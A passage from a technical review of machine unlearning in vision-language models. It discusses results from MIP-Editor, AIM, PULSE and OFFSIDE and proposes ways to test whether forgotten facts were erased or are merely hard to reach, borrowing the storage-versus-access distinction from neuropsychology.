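| MIP-Editor, text path only | 36.0% | 41.6% | 31.6% | 46.0% |
| Both paths, without the push to a random direction | 43.6% | 42.8% | 46.0% | 52.1% |
| MIP-Editor, both paths | 4.8% | 9.6% | 58.2% | 36.8% |

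In this test, MANU did far more damage with text than with pictures. With pictures, accuracy fell by about 3 points for both groups of people, so there was no sign of targeted forgetting. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, MANU changed none of the four scores by more than 1.6 points.

Editing only the visual path left text accuracy on the people to forget unchanged at 49.6%, as it should. Editing only the text path lowered text accuracy by 8.0 points for the people to forget and 1.2 for the people to keep. With pictures, the same edit lowered accuracy more for the people to keep (6.1 points) than for the people to forget (3.2 points). Text-only unlearning in UNLINK-VL similarly caused targeted forgetting in text but mostly general damage on pictures.

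Editing both paths lowered text accuracy on people the model was meant to forget by 40 points, five times as much as editing the text path alone. If the edits were pure lesions, adding one in the vision encoder could not change any text-only answer. The extra loss must come from the backbone neurons, so MIP-Editor probably changed those neurons differently when it trained both paths together.

In the fifth row, the lesion seems to do little by itself. Without the push to a random direction, picture accuracy on the people to forget was higher than in the original model. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that removing neurons isn't enough. But accuracy on the people to keep also rose, by 8 points with pictures, which would be a strange effect of removing neurons, so this version may have included some ordinary training.

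The full method's scores also reflect more than forgetting. Its 4.8% accuracy is far below chance, which again suggests avoidance or answers in the wrong form. For the people the model was meant to remember, accuracy rose by 20 points on pictures but fell by 10 on text, so a tester who checked only pictures would think the edit had improved the model.

### Separate regions are not separate neurons

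If identity and visual perception used different neurons, a lesion could remove what a model knows about a person without affecting its perception. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) reported a seemingly similar separation in *AIM*. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench and recorded the backbone's last-layer vectors just before it answered questions about identity, such as the profession of the person in the picture, and about perception, such as whether the person wears glasses.

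The vectors for identity and perception questions fell into distinct regions, with identity vectors grouped by person and perception vectors by type of question. But two regions can use the same neurons in different combinations, as the experiments of Saha and colleagues showed. Fine-tuning also sharpened the separation. The cosine similarity between the direction along which the vectors varied most and the difference between the two groups rose from 0.65 to 0.99.

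Lee and colleagues used this result to design a trained edit, not a lesion. They first learn a pattern of pixel changes that makes the model say it doesn't know the person when they add the pattern to a photograph. They then train the vision encoder until the unaltered photograph gives the same vectors as the altered one. Each training step changes weight $i$ by

$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\,\frac{g_i}{F_i},$$

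where $\eta$ sets the step size, $g_i$ is the gradient of the forgetting loss and $F_i$ estimates how much the weight matters for pictures of the people to keep. If two weights have the same gradient, but one matters ten times as much for those pictures, it moves only a tenth as far. The edit therefore mostly changes weights that matter little to other people's pictures, wherever they are in the encoder.

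The backbone stays frozen, so the model can still answer text-only questions about the person. After AIM, 82.7% of the answers to perception questions about the forgotten people had the same meaning as before, compared with 33.3% after MMUnlearner. However, AIM also caused less forgetting, lowering multiple-choice accuracy on those people from 39.2% to 35.2%, while MMUnlearner lowered it to 29.6%.

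Knowing where an edit was made is not enough to predict its effects. Lee and colleagues tested a variant of AIM that applied the same three loss terms directly to the encoder, without first fixing the target vectors. Both versions changed only the encoder and aimed to forget the same people. Accuracy on real celebrities fell from 52.3% to 19.3% with the variant, but only to 51.7% with the normal version.

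### Finding the site by putting parts back

Most fine-tuning changes several parts at once. To find out which change caused a loss, a tester can put the original parts back one at a time:

1. Save the model from immediately before the edit. For AIM, that means the model already fine-tuned on MLLMU-Bench, not the LLaVA that anyone can download.
2. Run the matched text and picture questions on the original and the edited model.
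3. Copy the original encoder into the edited model and run the questions again.
4. Put the edited encoder back, and repeat with the projector and then with the backbone.
5. If restoring the backbone helps, restore its layers in blocks, for instance eight at a time.

This needs no training, only copies of the weights. With LoRA, switching off the added matrices in one part has the same effect.

In this invented example, fine-tuning lowers picture accuracy by 28 points and text accuracy by 2:

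| Model | Text | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86% | 80% |
| Edited | 84% | 52% |
| Edited, with the original encoder | 84% | 73% |
| Edited, with the original projector | 84% | 55% |
| Edited, with the original backbone | 86% | 57% |

Restoring the encoder recovers 21 of the 28 points lost, so the change to the encoder is probably the main cause. The gains of 3 and 5 points from restoring the other parts could be due to chance if the test has only 200 facts. The three gains sum to 29 points, but this is not a concern because the effects of separate parts need not sum to the total loss.

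The text column is a check on the test itself. Restoring the encoder or projector can't change text-only answers, and restoring the backbone has to bring back the original ones. If either result doesn't hold, something is wrong with the test.

The tester should also put the edited encoder into the original model. If picture accuracy falls from 80% to about 60%, the encoder change alone is enough to cause most of the loss. If accuracy stays near 80%, the change does harm only in combination with changes elsewhere.

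### When the parts no longer fit

When training changes two parts together, either may not work with the original version of the other, which may also explain part of the drop after Yu and Ananiadou's hard merge. Suppose fine-tuning doubles every value that the projector outputs and halves the backbone weights that multiply those values. The two changes cancel out, so the edited model answers picture questions as well as before. Restoring only the original projector halves the signal, and restoring only the original backbone doubles it, so both mixed models may fail even though the edit did no harm.

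Accuracy can drop when a tester puts the original projector back in, only because the edited projector fits the edited backbone better. The tester could easily misread this drop as a sign that the edited projector contains some new visual ability.

A mismatch can also hide where a real loss occurred. If the edit damaged the projector and the backbone partly adapted to its poor output, restoring only the projector may barely improve accuracy, because the restored output no longer matches what the backbone adapted to. Restoring both parts would recover the lost accuracy.

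Testers should therefore restore pairs of parts as well as single ones. With three parts, that makes six mixed models. Restoring two parts is the same as putting the third, edited part into the original model, so these six also cover the reverse test.

To help measure the mismatch, the tester can train a control copy of the model on neutral data, check that it has lost no abilities, and make the same swaps in it. If restoring the projector lowers the control copy's picture accuracy by 10 points, a similar drop in the edited model is only weak evidence of where its visual ability lies.

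A model edited with AIM would be a good test of the procedure, because only its encoder changed. Restoring the encoder should undo the whole loss, and restoring the projector or backbone should change nothing. MIP-Editor would be a harder case because it edits both paths. If the tester restored the encoder, the remaining loss on pictures would show how much the edited backbone neurons cause by themselves.

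## Is the ability gone, or only out of reach from one modality?

Restoring a model's original parts can show where an edit did its damage, but not whether the edited model still has the knowledge it appears to have lost, because the restored parts may contain that knowledge. Testers have to look for it in the edited model itself.

Neuropsychologists face the same problem with patients who no longer understand a word or recognise an object. In 1979, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice distinguished storage disorders, in which damage has destroyed the knowledge, from access disorders, in which the knowledge is intact but the patient cannot reliably reach it.

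### Signs of lost storage and lost access

A patient who has lost the meaning of "camel" should fail on camels every time. Warrington and Shallice took variable performance as a sign of an access disorder, according to *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*. Access patients also tend to benefit from cues, according to *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition*. Repetition usually helps people, but access patients get worse as they repeatedly match words to pictures from a small set of related items, as Thompson, Robson and colleagues (2015) explain in *Varieties of semantic ‘access’ deficit in Wernicke’s aphasia and semantic aphasia*.

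These signs don't always separate the two disorders. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* describes three patients who failed on the same items in naming and matching tasks, which suggests lost storage. They could name other items, but did much worse when the photographs appeared for 20 milliseconds instead of 300. The paper interprets this as an additional access disorder, although a shorter exposure also makes a picture harder to see.

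Critics also object that the signs depend on a theory of how storage and access fail. A store made noisy by damage could give variable answers, and a permanently blocked route to one item would produce the same failure every time. *Evaluating semantic control with transcranial magnetic stimulation* identifies four main theories of access disorders and concludes that none explains all the patients' behaviour.

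### What the distinction predicts for a VLM

In a VLM, storage would be whatever in the weights connects Taylor Swift with West Reading, and access would be the processing that reaches that connection from her name or photograph. If training erased the connection, the model should fail whether the question names her or shows her photograph. If training broke only the route from the photograph, the model should still answer correctly when the question names her. *Semantic Function in Mild Cognitive Impairment* applies the same reasoning to people. Its patients had difficulty with both words and pictures, whether they answered by speaking, writing or pointing, so the paper infers a loss of meaning rather than a problem with one kind of input or output.

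However, an access problem can affect both modalities. Thompson and colleagues distinguish between difficulty getting from a sound or image to its meaning and difficulty controlling which knowledge to retrieve. Patients with Wernicke's aphasia are notably worse with spoken words than with pictures, whereas patients with semantic aphasia have trouble with both. A VLM that has learned to decline every question about Taylor Swift resembles the patients with semantic aphasia only in that it fails in both modalities and may still have the knowledge.

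The prediction also assumes a single store. McCarthy and Warrington explained TOB's difficulty with spoken names by proposing separate stores for words and pictures. Similarly, a model taught with separate text and picture questions might learn one connection from a name to an answer and another from a face to the same answer. Erasing one connection would destroy stored information but harm only one modality.

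| What the training did | Question with the name | Question with the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Erased a shared fact | Fails | Fails |
| Taught the model to decline | Fails | Fails |
| Broke the route from the photograph to a shared fact | Passes | Fails |
| Erased a separate connection from the photograph to the answer | Passes | Fails |

Each pattern of scores has at least two explanations, so a pair of accuracy scores can't establish what happened to the fact.

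### A broken link in PULSE?

*PULSE* found a large difference between modalities after unlearning and suggested a broken link as the cause. It used LoRA to teach LLaVA-1.5-13B facts about 100 invented people from MLLMU-Bench, then gradient ascent to make the model unlearn 50 of them. Each person had five text-only questions and five questions with a picture. The unlearning data included both kinds, so unlike UNLINK-VL, this experiment didn't test whether forgetting transfers to a modality left out of that data.

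The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMBench measures general ability with pictures.

| Parts trained during unlearning | Forget, picture | Forget, text | Keep, picture | Keep, text | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Projector and backbone | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 71.1 |
| Backbone only | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 48.8 |

When unlearning changed both the projector and the backbone, the model's accuracy on questions about the people it was meant to forget fell by 68.4 points with pictures and 41.6 points with text. *PULSE* suggests that the training may merely "break the alignment between image and knowledge", so the model fails when shown a face but still has the information.

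The text loss must come from changes in the backbone, because a broken link can't explain it. The loss also wasn't specific to the people the model was supposed to forget, since text accuracy fell even more, by 47.6 points, on the people it was supposed to remember.

The text score may overstate how much ability remains, because the example question in the paper is multiple-choice and some correct answers could be guesses. If the questions have four options, guessing would score 25%, and the model had lost about 80% of its original advantage over guessing in text. The picture score of 9.6% is well below 25%, so the model probably often avoided choosing an option or answered in the wrong form, which could explain part of the gap between the modalities.

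When only the backbone changed, the gap between picture and text scores shrank to 8.4 points, but the MMBench score fell to 48.8%. *PULSE* suggests that a trainable projector lets the model fail on the targets easily, by breaking the link between image and knowledge. With the projector frozen, unlearning has to disrupt the backbone more, which harms other abilities.

This is plausible if the break is narrow. The model with the retrained projector still scored 71.1% on MMBench, whose questions also come with pictures, so most visual information must have reached the backbone. The damage may have been limited to faces, or to the invented people. Accuracy with pictures also fell by 55.2 points for the people the model was supposed to remember, which fits both possibilities.

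The two runs may also have changed the backbone by different amounts, because a trainable projector might have absorbed some of the change. The comparison covers one unlearning method and gives one result for each setting, without showing how much results vary across random seeds.

The design of *PULSE* can't show whether the model lost the facts or only the link from pictures to those facts. *PULSE* doesn't report a recognition probe or present the text and picture questions as matched pairs. Both would help distinguish the two cases, as would restoring the original projector, although a mismatch between that projector and the changed backbone could hide a recovery.

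Unlearning real celebrities revealed even less about whether the model still stored the facts. *PULSE* selected 45 celebrities the original model knew well and tried to make it forget 20 of them. All three methods cut the model's MMBench score by more than 90%, compared with at most about 10% when unlearning the invented people. A model this damaged fails at almost everything, so its failures on celebrity questions don't show that it lost those particular facts.

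### Asking for the fact in another way

The simplest way to check whether a model has retained a fact is to ask for it another way. If the model can't give Taylor Swift's birthplace when shown her photograph but answers "West Reading" when given her name, it still has the fact. Testers need to ask enough questions to rule out lucky guesses. Even then, the result doesn't show whether training broke the path from the photograph to a shared store of facts or erased a separate link between the photograph and the birthplace.

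New photographs and wordings can provide similar evidence. Testers can't check Warrington and Shallice's consistency sign by repeating a question, because many models would give the same answer each time. But if the model answers correctly from six of ten photographs, it still has the fact but can't retrieve it from the other four.

Chained questions test for a fact indirectly. In UNLINK-VL, both rewording and chaining questions reduced the apparent forgetting. A correct answer shows only that the model has enough information for that question. For example, it may store Taylor Swift's state of birth, Pennsylvania, but not the town.

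### Looking for the fact in the internal vectors

A model may carry information internally that it never puts into an answer. Researchers often look for this with a linear probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors while the model itself stays frozen. For a vector $h$ from a chosen layer, the probe estimates the probability of class $c$ as

$$P(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h + b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k \cdot h + b_k}}.$$

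The tester fits the weights $w$ and offsets $b$ to labelled examples. If the classes are countries of birth, the tester trains the probe on some people and tests it on others. Otherwise, the probe could learn Taylor Swift's country from her label during training instead of finding it in the model.

Names and faces give hints about nationality, so a probe for birthplace can succeed even if the model never knew where anyone was born. Suppose the probe is right 70% of the time on an unlearned model and 45% of the time on a model that never learned the facts. The probe can score 45% without the facts, so only the 25-point difference is evidence that the unlearned model retained something.

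To compare modalities, the tester can train the probe on questions with names and apply it to questions with photographs. If the probe works on new people only when the question names them, photographs don't produce the information in the same form at that layer. The information may still appear in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

A probe reads the vectors the model produces for one input, not everything its weights contain. If a photograph no longer triggers recall of a fact, a probe on that input can fail even though the weights still store the fact. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model can use the information in an answer.

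Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how much training changed the internal vectors overall. The tester gives the same inputs to the original and the unlearned model, puts the resulting vectors in the rows of matrices $X$ and $Y$, and shifts each column to average zero. Linear CKA is then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

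where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of vectors match apart from a rotation or an overall change of scale.

Balaji and Ren measured CKA, corrected for small samples, on 100 inputs of each kind. After text-only unlearning, LLaVA refused nearly all harmful image requests, but CKA for harmful images was still 0.95. They infer from this that LLaVA's processing of the images had barely changed. In the other five combinations of model and unlearning modality, CKA was lower where transfer was stronger.

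CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors vary most, so a CKA of 0.95 doesn't prove that particular information survived. Suppose the vectors have two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 100 and 1, and the fact depends only on the direction with variance 1. Setting the values along that direction to zero erases the fact from these vectors, but CKA is still 0.99995. Multiplying those values by 10 instead loses no information, but CKA falls to 0.71.

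### Retraining and the return of football rumours

Testers can also briefly train the unlearned model again and see what returns. The largest experiment of this kind with pictures is *OFFSIDE* (2025), which uses transfer rumours about 80 Premier League footballers. It taught Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from four pictures of each player, one of them tied to a rumour. It then applied five methods meant to make the models unlearn the answers attached to the rumour picture. Finally, it trained all the models further on a new picture of each player with corrected information.

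GPT-4o graded the free-form answers from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy, fluency and relevance. These results are for the 7-billion-parameter model on the questions it was meant to forget. Preference optimisation here trains the model to favour replies such as "I don't know".

| Model or method | Multiple-choice accuracy before retraining | Free-answer score before retraining | Free-answer score after retraining |
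|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the rumours | 49.4% | 3.67 | Not reported |
| Taught, with no unlearning | 64.4% | 9.86 | 8.36 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.7% | 4.97 | 8.49 |
| Gradient difference | 23.5% | 6.56 | 7.87 |
| KL minimisation | 65.0% | 0.57 | 4.55 |
| Preference optimisation | 62.9% | 1.59 | 8.23 |
| NPO | 62.1% | 8.41 | 7.95 |

The free-answer score rose after retraining for every method except NPO. On the smaller model, it rose for every method except gradient ascent. *OFFSIDE* concludes that none of the methods truly removed the rumours.

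Even before retraining, the multiple-choice results offer some support for the view that the ability was not gone. After KL minimisation, the model almost never gave the right answer in free responses, but it chose the right option as often as before. According to *From Augustine of Hippo’s Memory Systems to Our Modern Taxonomy*, St Augustine made an early version of this argument when he held that we could not recognise a forgotten thing as right when reminded of it if it had been completely erased from the mind.

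The scores also depend on the form of the question. Gradient difference lowered multiple-choice accuracy to about chance, but the model's free answers remained fairly good. KL minimisation's free-answer score of 0.57 is below the stated minimum of 1 and far below the 3.67 of the model that had never learned the rumours, so it reflects unusable answers as well as any forgetting.

### Recovery or new learning?

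The retraining result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new training material seems to contain many of the test answers. Each picture in *OFFSIDE* has 14 questions. Eight ask for details that are the same for every picture of a player, such as name, nationality and height, so retraining on a new picture of that player teaches those answers again. The other six ask about details specific to the picture, such as a transfer fee.

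A model that had never seen the rumours could improve a lot from this. If it answered those eight questions perfectly after retraining and stayed at 3.67 on the other six, it would score about 7.3. The models' scores of around 8 could therefore come largely from new learning.

The model was supposed to keep the eight shared answers, such as a player's height, because they also belonged to pictures it was meant to remember. Unlearning only had to break the connection between those answers and the rumour picture. Their return therefore tells us more about whether the model can reach the answers from that picture than about whether it still stores them.

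Scoring only the six picture-specific answers would give a clearer test. If a model trained on the corrected transfer history gave the rumour again, it couldn't have learned the rumour from the retraining data. The model would still need to be compared with one trained only on the material to be kept, which *OFFSIDE* defines as the ideal result of unlearning but doesn't include in the retraining comparison.

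The same comparison would help interpret the multiple-choice scores. Some of the rise from 49.4% to about 64% could come from learning the shared answers through other pictures of the same players.

*OFFSIDE* also tried text-only unlearning and found that it didn't remove the rumours from answers to picture questions. The paper infers that the model's visual parts store some of the information. But the result would be the same if the backbone stored the rumours and unlearning had broken only the route to them from the player's name.

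A good retraining test keeps some forgotten facts out of the new training data. In an invented example, a tester retrains two models on 50 facts and tests them on 50 others:

| Model | Other 50 facts, before retraining | Other 50 facts, after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 10% | 60% |
| Never learned the facts | 10% | 15% |

The unlearned model gains 50 points, while the model that never learned the facts gains five, perhaps by learning the expected form of the answers. The 45-point difference is strong evidence of recovery. Both models might reach 95% on the 50 retrained facts, which would show only that they can learn those facts.

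The withheld facts must not follow from the facts used in retraining. If retraining includes the fact that someone is mayor of Lyon, a later correct answer about which country they work in does not count as recovery.

Relearning the same facts faster than the comparison model is weaker evidence. An unlearned model might already recognise the faces and need to learn only the facts, while the comparison model has to learn both. Teaching the comparison model the faces and names first would make the test fair.

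Retraining can also test the broken link that *PULSE* suggests. A tester could reteach the model which face belongs to which name, without mentioning any jobs or home towns. If the model then answered picture questions about those jobs and home towns correctly much more often than a comparison model that had learned the same faces and names, the facts must have survived the unlearning.

### When every test fails

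A model that fails all these tests may still retain the fact. If it answers none of 300 independent questions correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 1%, but only for questions of that kind. A new photograph, different wording or a few more training steps could still lead it to answer correctly.

Whether a model counts as having failed also depends on the test's threshold. Suppose the correct birthplace has a probability of 0.001% in a model that never learned it and 2% in the unlearned model. The unlearned model still outputs a wrong town because another answer is more probable, so an accuracy test records a complete loss. Comparing the probabilities would reveal the remaining trace. Even if the two models matched on this answer, they could still differ on another question or after retraining.

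For real people such as Taylor Swift, testers lack a comparison model that never learned the facts. As a partial substitute, they can use facts that the original model failed to recall before unlearning, about people it knew equally well. They would retrain the unlearned model on equal numbers of forgotten and never-known facts. If it learns both at the same rate, they have found no sign of retained knowledge, but the forgotten facts may still be in the model, suppressed too strongly for that amount of training to restore.
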